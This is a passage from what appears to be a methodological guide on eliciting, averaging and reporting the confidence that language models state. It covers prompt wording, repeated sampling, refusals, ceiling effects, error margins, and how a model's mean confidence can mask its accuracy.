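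Stated confidence that depends only on the question can score well on standard tests without containing any information about the particular answer. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, each question has a difficulty $d$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and both the probability that an answer is right and the stated confidence are $1 - d$. The calibration error is about 0.01, and a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time. Yet if the model answers a question of difficulty 0.5 ten times and gets five right, all ten answers have a confidence of 50%.

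Asking for the model's confidence before it answers makes sense when someone has to decide whether to give it the question at all. Asking afterwards makes more sense when they have to decide whether to check a particular answer, though this doesn't guarantee that the number depends on the answer. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the differences in confidence between groups with those inside a group. For stated confidence, the comparison gave 0.065 on average across nine models, while random numbers gave 0.091.

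### With or without reasoning

Written reasoning lets a model work through a question with several steps. It can change the answer as well as the confidence, and it makes replies longer and therefore more expensive. In the table, when confidence was requested separately after the answer, GPT-3.5 was slightly better calibrated if it had explained its reasoning before answering. It was still worse calibrated than when it was asked for the answer and confidence together, without reasoning. Tian and colleagues tried three ways of adding reasoning, and none noticeably improved calibration.

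Their questions mostly tested recall, which may need little reasoning, and their models came out before those that write long chains of reasoning by default, so the result may not hold for current models. Some models let the user switch this reasoning off, as Kim and Kang did with Qwen3.5-9B. A prompt that ends with "Write nothing else" controls only the visible reply, so two researchers could give the same model the same prompt, one with reasoning on and the other with it off.

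### One guess or several

Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident if they consider alternative answers first. Tian and colleagues applied this to models by asking for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and treating the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. Asked who the third US president was, a model might reply Jefferson at 80%, Adams at 10%, Madison at 5% and Monroe at 2%. This leaves a 3% chance that all four are wrong.

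Asking GPT-4 for four guesses reduced its calibration error on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056, and on TruthfulQA from 0.350 to 0.198. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, the error rose from 0.024 to 0.041.

Extra guesses did not make the stated confidence more useful for identifying mistakes. Tian and colleagues kept only the most confident answers, measured their accuracy, and averaged it over every possible cut-off. On SciQ, this average was 0.843 for GPT-4 with one guess and 0.815 with four. Calibration must therefore have improved mostly because the overall level of confidence was better.

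A researcher who has marked answers can correct the level of a model's stated confidence without asking for more guesses. Tian and colleagues fitted a single adjustment on a fifth of the questions and applied it to the rest. With one guess per question, this cut GPT-3.5's error on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. Asking for more guesses is useful mainly when there are no marked answers. A study of how confident a model normally sounds should ask for one guess, because users rarely ask for more than one.

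### A probability for every option

On a multiple-choice question, the prompt can ask for a probability for every option. This shows how the model divides its confidence among the options and lets the researcher check whether the numbers add up to 100%. They often don't if the model rates the options one at a time. In the MMLU test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the average total of the four ratings varied with how the prompt asked for confidence. It ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

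The usual remedy is to divide each rating by the total. If $r_j$ is the rating of option $j$, its rescaled probability is

$$p_j = \frac{r_j}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Suppose a model rates the four options of one question 90, 80, 20 and 10. These add up to 200, so rescaling them to total 100% lowers the top option from 90% to 45%. On another question the ratings are 80, 10, 5 and 5, which already total 100, so the top option stays at 80%. Rescaling therefore reverses which of the two answers the model appears more confident in. The new order is arguably better, since the model rated two options almost equally on the first question. But rescaling can change both the mean confidence and the measured discrimination, so a report should give the results before and after it.

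Rescaling is valid only if exactly one of the options is correct. Rescaling guesses at an open-ended question would leave no probability for all of them being wrong.

Chhikara (2025) found in *Mind the Confidence Gap* that showing the options also makes the question easier. He asked nine models each question twice, once as an open question and once with the right answer listed among three plausible wrong ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% with the list, and its calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037. On TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, but its calibration error rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083.

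Chhikara presents the list as a way to reduce overconfidence by making the model consider alternatives. But the list also includes the right answer as one of its four options. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 points with the list, while its calibration error fell by 41. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the rise in accuracy could explain most of that fall without any change in its confidence. The result therefore doesn't show how to get better-calibrated confidence on open questions, where nobody can supply the right answer in advance.

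### Different wordings of the same request

A researcher can phrase the request in many ways. Xia and colleagues tested seven versions on nine models, using 4,000 questions from four datasets. Three asked for a probability, on a scale of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% or 0 to 10. Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked the model to choose a phrase, either from a plain list or from lettered options. The models rated the same answers each time, and the researchers converted all the replies to a scale from 0 to 1.

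The standard deviation of each answer's confidence across the seven versions averaged 0.055 for GPT-4o and 0.249 for OLMo-7B, a small open model. Random numbers would have given 0.272, so OLMo-7B's confidence varied with the wording almost as much as if it had been random. Averages can hide extreme cases. GPT-4o rated one answer, about a children's television series, at 0.05 under one version and 0.95 under another.

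Changing the numerical scale or the key word generally had less effect than switching to phrases. Varying only the instructions for answering the question also had less effect. Xia and colleagues found that this produced an average standard deviation of 0.032 across all nine models, compared with 0.096 for different requests for confidence.

Meyer and colleagues used fewer models and questions but kept the versions closer in meaning. After the second request described earlier, they asked twice more for the models' confidence in the same answers. They asked once for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100, and once for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 1. The table compares each version with the original second request.

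| Model | New wording | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed the 0.8 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being correct | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being incorrect | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being correct | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being incorrect | 0.066 | 6.1% |

The threshold of 0.8 represents a practical rule, such as showing users an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 80%. Under such a rule, the change of wording alone would have reversed the decision for 4% to 9% of the answers. The averages measure the size of each change regardless of direction, so mean confidence did not necessarily rise or fall by 0.084.

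The study, a preprint, tested two models on 99 questions, so those percentages represent between four and nine answers. DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight, too few to establish which wording best separates right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet ran with its provider's default randomness because the interface did not accept another setting. Some of its changes might have appeared even if the researchers had repeated the same prompt. Sending the original wording twice would show how much of the change is due to the wording.

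Parts of the prompt that don't mention the number can also affect it. Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same.

The rewards stated in the prompt also matter. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average by answering, which is more than "I don't know" earns only if $p$ is above 0.7. The prompt also listed principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. If a model declined to answer, the researchers then required it to give its best guess and its confidence in that guess.

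On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini's calibration error over all the questions was 0.104 with this prompt, compared with 0.172 for the baseline that relied on stated confidence alone. Zong and colleagues gave no points and did not retrain the model, so the improvement came from the text of the prompt.

### What to record

A published result should include enough detail for someone else to send the same requests and process the replies in the same way. "We asked the model for its confidence" covers none of the choices above. The record should contain:

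- The full text of every message, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), persona, worked examples or mention of rewards.
- The number and order of the requests, which earlier messages the model could still see, and whether the answer appeared in the model's message or the user's.
- The exact model version and the dates of the requests, since providers update their models.
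- The settings for randomness and for reasoning, including any that the provider did not allow the researcher to change.
- The scale, the meaning of its two ends, and the rule for converting replies to probabilities. A reply of "1" means 1% on one scale and 100% on another.
- The rule for choosing among several guesses, and whether the researcher rescaled the probabilities.
- The number of refusals, replies outside the scale and replies that the program could not read, and what the researcher did with them. Kim and Kang dropped unreadable replies, which made up about 10% of the total in the worst case.
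- The raw replies, so that others can apply a different rule without running the models again.

Meyer and colleagues published their prompts, question identifiers, model names, random seeds and marking decisions. They also published hashes of the raw replies. A hash is a short code computed from the text, which readers can use to check whether a file has changed but not to recover the replies.

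## Averaging over repeats, questions and models

A researcher who asks four models 100 questions, three times each, gets 1,200 stated confidences. A single mean over all of them mixes repeats, questions and models, so averaging in steps is clearer.

### Three means and their order

Write $c_{mqr}$ for the confidence that model $m$ states on question $q$ in repeat $r$. With $R$ repeats, $Q$ questions and $M$ models, the steps are

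$$\bar c_{mq} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} c_{mqr}, \qquad \bar c_m = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q} \bar c_{mq}, \qquad \bar c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \bar c_m$$

| Mean | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| $\bar c_{mq}$, per question | How confident is this model, on average, when it answers this question? |
| $\bar c_m$, per model | How confident is this model on this set of questions? |
| $\bar c$, overall | How confident are these models on average, if each counts equally? |

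Averaging the correctness labels in the same way gives each model an accuracy $\bar y_m$ and a confidence gap $\bar c_m - \bar y_m$.

The order of averaging makes no difference if every question has the same number of readable replies from every model, but often the numbers differ. Suppose a model gives five readable replies to one question, all at 90%, and only one to another, at 30%. Pooling the six replies gives a mean of 80%. Averaging within each question first gives 60%, which is the better figure for the model, because one question shouldn't count five times as much as another just because a program could read more of its replies.

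Unreadable replies can also remove whole questions from the average. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1 mini for ten confidence ratings per question and averaged them. This produced a usable mean for 39 of 50 science questions but only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems, so the mean confidence of 92% on the mathematics is based on only those three problems.

### Repeats that give different answers

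Suppose a researcher asks a model five times where a little-known painter was born. The replies are Vienna (95%), Vienna (95%), Budapest (90%), Ljubljana (90%) and Trieste (95%). The mean stated confidence is 93%, but it averages over four different claims and isn't the model's confidence in any one of them.

The painter was born in only one city, so at most two of the five replies can be right. Accuracy over these replies is therefore at most 40%, and the model is overconfident by at least 53 percentage points. The researcher can work this out without knowing where the painter was born.

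It is more useful to group the replies by answer before averaging:

| Answer | Replies | Mean confidence when given | Sample agreement | Confidence-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 2 | 95% | 40% | 40.9% |
| Budapest | 1 | 90% | 20% | 19.4% |
| Ljubljana | 1 | 90% | 20% | 19.4% |
| Trieste | 1 | 95% | 20% | 20.4% |

The last column uses a formula from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023). It divides the total confidence of the replies that give a particular answer by the total confidence of all the replies. For Vienna this is $(95 + 95)/465$, or 40.9%. The model stated nearly the same confidence every time, so the weighted figure is close to the sample agreement.

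Reporting only "Vienna, 95%" would hide the disagreement between repeats, so a report should also state how much they agreed. *DirEAG* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that agreement between repeats was a strong basis for choosing an answer and for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. Its method, which learns from data how to combine several confidence reports, had a lower calibration error than plain averaging in most settings.

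To average the model's confidence in one claim, the researcher can use a second request each time to ask how confident the model is in "Vienna". Taking the mean then reduces random variation in the stated number without mixing in the model's confidence in other cities.

Repeats also need to be separate. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an exploratory online post, asked four models for the total playing time of a season in eight sports leagues. The replies became artificially consistent when the chat products' memory feature was on, so the post switched it off and started a new conversation for each of five repeats. For a Finnish women's basketball league, Gemini 3 Flash stated 90% confidence in an answer that was almost 30% off. The post notes that four repeats might have missed such outliers.

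Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. In Ding's study, 53 graduate students collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On very difficult science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results.

### A high mean across several models

Suppose five models all give "Vienna" as a person's birthplace, with a mean confidence of 90%, so the mean concerns a single claim. If each model had a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, the chance that all five were wrong would be 1 in 100,000. But if all five had learned the birthplace from the same mistaken encyclopedia entry, they would all be wrong, and their mean confidence would still be 90%.

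Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if the models came from different companies.

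In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes could not identify which one.

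Ding also checked whether models from different companies made the same errors on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of these, and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15. Given how often each model chose each letter, about five matches would be expected by chance. All four models missed the same six questions. Some of those six may have faulty reference answers, so a confident, shared "error" is a good reason to check the reference answer before concluding that the models are wrong.

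The overall mean also depends on which models the researcher includes. Two Llama models in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Including both in an average comes close to counting one model twice. Listing each model's mean separately in a table avoids this problem.

### The mix of questions

Suppose a test has 80 easy questions on geography, where a model's mean confidence is 95%, and 20 hard ones on medieval history, where it is 75%. The mean over all the questions is

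$$\frac{80 \times 95 + 20 \times 75}{100} = 91\%$$

The mean of the two topic means is $(95 + 75)/2 = 85\%$. This figure and the mean over all questions are both correct. The mean over all questions gives each question equal weight, so geography counts four times as much as history. The mean of the topic means gives each topic equal weight, so one history question counts as much as four geography questions.

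Equal weight per question makes sense if the test has the same mix of topics as the questions people will ask. If it has more geography questions only because they were easier to write, the 80-to-20 split is arbitrary, and equal topic weights may be fairer. A researcher who knows the mix in actual use can weight the topics by it. If users ask about history 60% of the time, the mean is $0.4 \times 95 + 0.6 \times 75 = 83\%$.

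Accuracy and confidence should be averaged with the same weights. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the history questions. Its accuracy is then 82% per question and 70% as a mean of topic means. The corresponding confidence figures are 91% and 85%, so the gap is 9 points with the first weighting and 15 with the second. Subtracting the 70% accuracy from the 91% confidence would mix the two weightings and give a gap of 21 points, which has no useful meaning.

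Weights affect published results too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on reading charts, with 34 one-step questions and 68 two-step questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.6% of the one-step questions right and 92.6% of the two-step ones. Its overall accuracy was 84.3%, but it would be 80.1% if both kinds counted equally. The results table gives its mean confidence, 97.8%, only for the whole quiz, so readers can't recalculate the gap between confidence and accuracy with other weights. They could if the table listed the number of questions, mean confidence and accuracy for each kind of question.

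### Refusals

Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions with a mean confidence of 92% and refuses the other 30. The mean over all 100 depends on how the researcher handles the refusals.

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Mean confidence |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 92% |
| Count each as 25% | 71.9% |
| Count each as 0% | 64.4% |

If refusals are left out, the mean shows how confident the model is when it answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted each refusal as 25%, treating it as a blind guess among four options. For open questions, 25% would be too high because a blind guess is almost never right.

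Accuracy has to treat refusals the same way as confidence does. If refusals are left out of both and 63 of the 70 answers are right, accuracy is 90% and the gap is 2 points. Under the 25% rule, each refusal also has a 25% chance of being right, so expected accuracy is 70.5% and the gap is 1.4 points. Each refusal counted this way has an expected gap of zero, which makes a model that often refuses look better calibrated on average. A worse mistake is to leave refusals out of the mean confidence but count them as wrong answers. The gap would then be $92 - 63 = 29$ points, even though the model was nearly calibrated on the questions it answered.

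A model that refuses the hardest questions will usually have a higher mean confidence on the questions it answers than a model that attempts every question. A comparison of the two should therefore include the mean over the questions that both answered. Alternatively, the researcher can ask for a best guess and a confidence after each refusal, as Zong and colleagues did, which avoids inventing values for the refused questions. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions with a mean confidence of 92%, and its guesses on the other 30 averaged 40%, its mean over all 100 would be 76.4%.

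A model can refuse for reasons other than uncertainty. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for particular words from well-known books, most of the refusals were about copyright. Unreadable replies aren't random either. In another study of trivia questions, described in the next part, a program failed to read 18.8% of the replies with right answers and 10.1% of those with wrong ones. Leaving out the unreadable replies therefore lowers the measured accuracy.

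### Ceiling effects

A *ceiling effect* occurs when nearly all values lie near the top of a scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) found a severe one in seven small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Cacioli gave the models 524 questions from TriviaQA and asked them to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of a model's readable replies stated a confidence of 95% or more, although the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two of the models never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 replies.

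When a model's stated confidence is almost constant, harder questions lower its accuracy but barely change its mean confidence, so the gap between the two grows by nearly the full drop in accuracy. Ranking such models by this gap is therefore almost the same as ranking them by accuracy.

The few lower values contained some information. When Cacioli averaged each question's confidence over the seven models, the averages had a rank correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. But a user who sees one reply from one model will nearly always see a number near 100.

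Cacioli used one short prompt to ask for percentages and always took the model's most probable next token. He notes that other prompts might produce more varied confidence. He also tried a prompt with ten phrases instead of percentages, but accuracy under it fell below 5% in five of the seven models, so the results did not settle whether a different prompt would produce more variation.

Larger models also use few confidence values. In Dai and Wang's study of confidence scales, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies on the 0–100 scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% in 68.4% of its replies, and was right in 79% of those.

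Some recent models rarely state very high confidence. On questions about satellite images in *EarthRecord* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 stated at least 90% confidence in only 1.9% of its runs, and was right in all of those. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1% of its runs, and was right in 84.9% of those. An average over the two models would hide this difference.

Reports should therefore show the full distribution of confidence for each model. A bar chart or a table with the number of replies at each value is enough, ideally with right and wrong answers counted separately. The median and the share of replies at 95% or above are useful additions, but they can't replace the full distribution.

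A mean can reveal little about a distribution. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that 97.7% of replies from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, were at the top of the confidence scale, while 57.2% of its answers were right. He then trained the model to state a confidence based on how often it had answered each training question correctly in ten attempts. On 1,000 new questions, the trained model stated 5% confidence 494 times and 95% confidence 498 times. The mean of these replies is about 50%, although each was either 5% or 95%.

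### Margins of error for means and gaps

Even a carefully weighted mean depends on which questions were asked, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. The *standard error* estimates how much the mean would typically vary from one such sample to another.

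For the confidence gap, first calculate the difference between confidence and correctness on each question, $d_q = \bar c_{mq} - \bar y_{mq}$. The mean of these differences, $\bar d$, is the gap. Its standard error and approximate 95% margin are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_q (d_q - \bar d)^2}{Q(Q-1)}}, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

The same formula gives the margin for mean confidence if $\bar c_{mq}$ replaces $d_q$.

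Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 85 out of 100 questions right. Its gap is 5 points. The confidence never varies, so all the uncertainty comes from the accuracy:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

The margin of error is about 7 points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to +12. That range includes slight underconfidence, no gap, and substantial overconfidence. The margin for the mean confidence alone would be zero here, so a precise mean confidence doesn't imply a precise gap.

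Four times as many questions would halve the margin to 3.5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,900 questions at the same accuracy.

These margins are approximations, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model states the same confidence for every answer and gets all 100 questions right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a model with a true error rate of 3% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

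### Repeats are not extra questions

Suppose the researcher asks each of the 100 questions three times and gets 300 replies. If the model gives the same answer all three times, the repeats add no information about the gap, and the correct margin in the example is still 7 points. Treating the replies as 300 independent questions would reduce the margin to 4 points and make the 5-point gap look like clear evidence of overconfidence.

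Usually the repeats agree partly. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses a standard formula from survey research for this, the design effect:

$$1 + \rho\,(R - 1)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between repeats of the same question. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. With three repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so 300 replies are equivalent to 150 independent questions and the margin is 5.7 points.

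Adding new questions is usually more valuable than repeating the same ones, because repeats don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second repeat reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variation between questions.

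A researcher can also estimate the margin by *resampling by question*, a form of the method statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Keep all the repeats of each question together.
2. Draw $Q$ questions at random from the $Q$ in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the confidence gap for this new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

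In a small example, a model answers four questions three times each and always states 90% confidence. It gets 3, 3, 2 and 0 of the repeats right, so its accuracy is 8/12 and its gap is 23 points. One draw might contain the first and third questions once and the fourth twice, giving 5 right out of 12 and a gap of 48 points. Another might contain the first question twice and the second and third once, giving 11 right out of 12 and a gap of −2 points. The wide spread is correct because the twelve replies cover only four questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this kind of resampling.

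Related questions should stay together as well. If a test contains five claims about each of 20 people, the researcher should draw people, each with all five claims, instead of individual claims. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

When two models answer the same questions, the margin of error for the difference between their means should be calculated from the differences on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, and subtracting one model's values from the other's cancels this shared variation. If the two sets of values have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if each model answered a separate set of questions.

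Different models' answers to the same question are not independent observations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models that act as judges and vote on which of two systems did better. In up to 28% of the comparisons, counting every vote as independent gave a statistically significant winner, while a test that allowed for correlated votes on the same item did not. For an overall mean confidence, each resampling draw should keep all the models' replies to a question together. The resulting margin of error applies only to the models in the study, since they are not a random sample of all language models.

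## What a high mean confidence leaves unanswered

A mean confidence of 90% is the average of the confidence levels a model stated, and it doesn't depend on whether the answers were right. Two models can therefore have the same mean even if one is correct far more often than the other.

### Four models with the same mean

Four invented models each answer 100 questions:

- Model A states 90% every time and gets 90 answers right.
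- Model B states 100% for 80 answers, all of them right, and 50% for the other 20, of which 10 are right.
- Model C states 90% every time and gets 60 answers right.
- Model D states 100% for 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 80% for the other 50, all of them right.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
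| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 94.4% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 60% | +30 points | 90% | 90% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 0 | 88.9% | 100% |

These models all have the same mean confidence, and only C has a different confidence gap. But A, B and D differ in how much their stated confidence helps someone who has time to check only some of the answers. Checking the 20 answers B gave at 50% confidence would catch all ten of its errors. Checking D's 50 less confident answers would catch none, because all ten of its errors are among the answers it gave at 100%. A's stated confidence gives no reason to check one answer before another.

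The gap misses D's problem because it is itself an average. If a model states confidence $p_k$ in $n_k$ of its $n$ answers, and a share $a_k$ of those are right, then

$$\bar c - \bar y = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(p_k - a_k)$$

For D this is $0.5 \times (1.00 - 0.80) + 0.5 \times (0.80 - 1.00) = 0$. The model is 20 points overconfident at one level and 20 points underconfident at the other, and the two errors cancel. (The expected calibration error ignores the signs, so it would be 0.20.)

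Readers cannot tell from the mean alone how many answers are right, whether each level of confidence matches the accuracy at that level, or whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The results may also differ between kinds of question. Even A, which is perfectly calibrated over its 100 answers, might have got 50 out of 50 right in geography and 40 out of 50 in history. Its 90% confidence would then be too low for geography and too high for history.

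The mean puts some limits on the distribution of confidence. If it is 90%, the answers fall short of 100% by 10 points on average, so at most 20% of them can have a confidence of 50% or lower. B is exactly at this limit. If the mean is 100%, every answer must be at 100%, and the stated confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But without correctness labels, neither mean limits how accurate the answers can be, unless some answers contradict each other.

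### Confident models that are often wrong

Some real models have been more extreme than model C. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models whether each of 250 logical arguments was valid, and then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a score of 100. Mistral Large 2 gave 100 to 79% of its answers and 95 to the rest, a mean of about 99. The models answered between 62% and 70% of the questions correctly, and guessing would get 50%.

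A score of 100 didn't mean the model would keep its answer either. In a separate test, Pawitan and Holmes followed each answer with the request "Please think again carefully". GPT-4-turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers to the logic questions, but also 83% of its right ones. The request may have suggested that the first answer was wrong. On another task, the models changed fewer answers when the prompt presented double-checking as routine.

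That other task was 187 questions about what caused an event, on which GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo had similar accuracy (67% and 71%). GPT-4o gave a score of 95 or more to 40% of its answers, and got 80% of those right, compared with 60% of the others. GPT-4-turbo gave such scores to 78% of its answers, and got 72% of those right, compared with 71% of the others. GPT-4-turbo was therefore the more confident model, but a user could learn almost nothing from its high scores about which answers to trust.

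*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar et al., 2025) made a larger comparison, using 655 four-option questions from licensing exams in five medical specialties. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice, which made 1,965 versions in all. Twelve models answered them and divided 100% confidence among the four options. The table lists the results in order of mean confidence, with the gaps calculated from the published figures.

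| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap (points) | Confidence when right minus when wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 86.5% | 59.1% | +27.4 | +1.6 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 84.3% | 50.6% | +33.7 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 84.1% | 66.0% | +18.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.3% | 49.0% | +33.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 48.4% | +31.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama OpenBio | 77.9% | 59.2% | +18.7 | −0.4 |
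| Qwen2 7B | 75.5% | 46.0% | +29.5 | −1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7% | 74.0% | −4.3 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.5% | 71.7% | −3.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 73.8% | −10.8 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.7% | 57.8% | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.3% | 63.4% | −6.1 | +5.9 |

GPT-3.5 had a higher mean confidence than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was right 49% of the time, compared with 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The seven most confident models were all overconfident by at least 18 points, while the other five had a mean confidence slightly below their accuracy or almost equal to it. Across all twelve models, confidence averaged 73.9% and accuracy averaged 59.9%, a gap of 14 points, but no single model had a gap within 4 points of that average.

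Qwen2 72B's mean confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, yet its confidence was on average only 2.1 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. The standard deviations within the two groups were 20 and 19 points, so a difference of 2.1 points would hardly help a doctor decide which answers to check.

The paper's abstract reports that the largest difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers was 5.4 points, for GPT-4o, but its tables show 5.9 points for Llama 3 70B. Four models were more confident on average when they were wrong, though the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2 7B.

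Omar and colleagues also report that the more accurate models were less confident. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence when right was −0.40, with a P value of .001. That P value can't come from twelve models. For a correlation $r$ among $n$ independent pairs, the usual test uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With $r = -0.40$ and $n = 12$, $t$ is −1.38 and the P value is about .20, much larger than the published one. The methods section describes a correlation "across models and medical fields", which explains the difference. Twelve models and five specialties make 60 pairs, and using $n = 60$ gives a $t$ of −3.32 and a P value of about .0015, close to the published one.

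But the five pairs from one model are not independent, because a model that is very confident about surgery is usually very confident about psychiatry too. With one pair per model, taken from the overall results, the correlation is about −0.43 and the P value is about .17. So higher mean confidence did not indicate higher accuracy among these twelve models, but the study doesn't establish that better models are generally less confident.

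### Hard questions and easy ones

The same model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. The 9-point average gap that Michael and colleagues found across eleven models includes results in both directions. The models were overconfident on the law-school logic problems, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. All except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on the science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test.

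In LifeEval, a test of predicting a person's age at death, models showed the hard-easy effect on a single kind of question. They were 24.6 points overconfident on average when the prediction had to be within one year of the true age, and 11.5 points underconfident when it had to be within 20 years.

Michael and colleagues also measured how strongly each model showed the effect. They defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability of success for the best possible guess, and calculated how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy when questions get harder. A slope of about 1 means that confidence stays the same however hard the question is. These are the results for five of the models:

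| Model | Mean confidence | Mean probability of success | Confidence gap (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | +26.8 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 | 0.327 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | −0.1 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | +2.8 | 0.053 |

The gaps for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 2.5 points, but their slopes were very different. DeepSeek-R1's confidence followed question difficulty closely. GPT-4o's slope implies that its overconfidence would be about 48 points higher on a question with a 10% chance of success than on one with a 90% chance. Its small average gap depended on LifeEval's mix of hard and easy questions, and a harder mix would have made the model look much more overconfident.

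The five models marketed as reasoning models did better on this measure than the six others, which the study calls chat models. The average slope was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. The average correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of success was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

The chat models also rounded more than the reasoning models. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. If a model had no preference for round numbers, about 21% of its whole-number percentages would be multiples of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to that, at 18.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4, another reasoning model, was at 98.8%.

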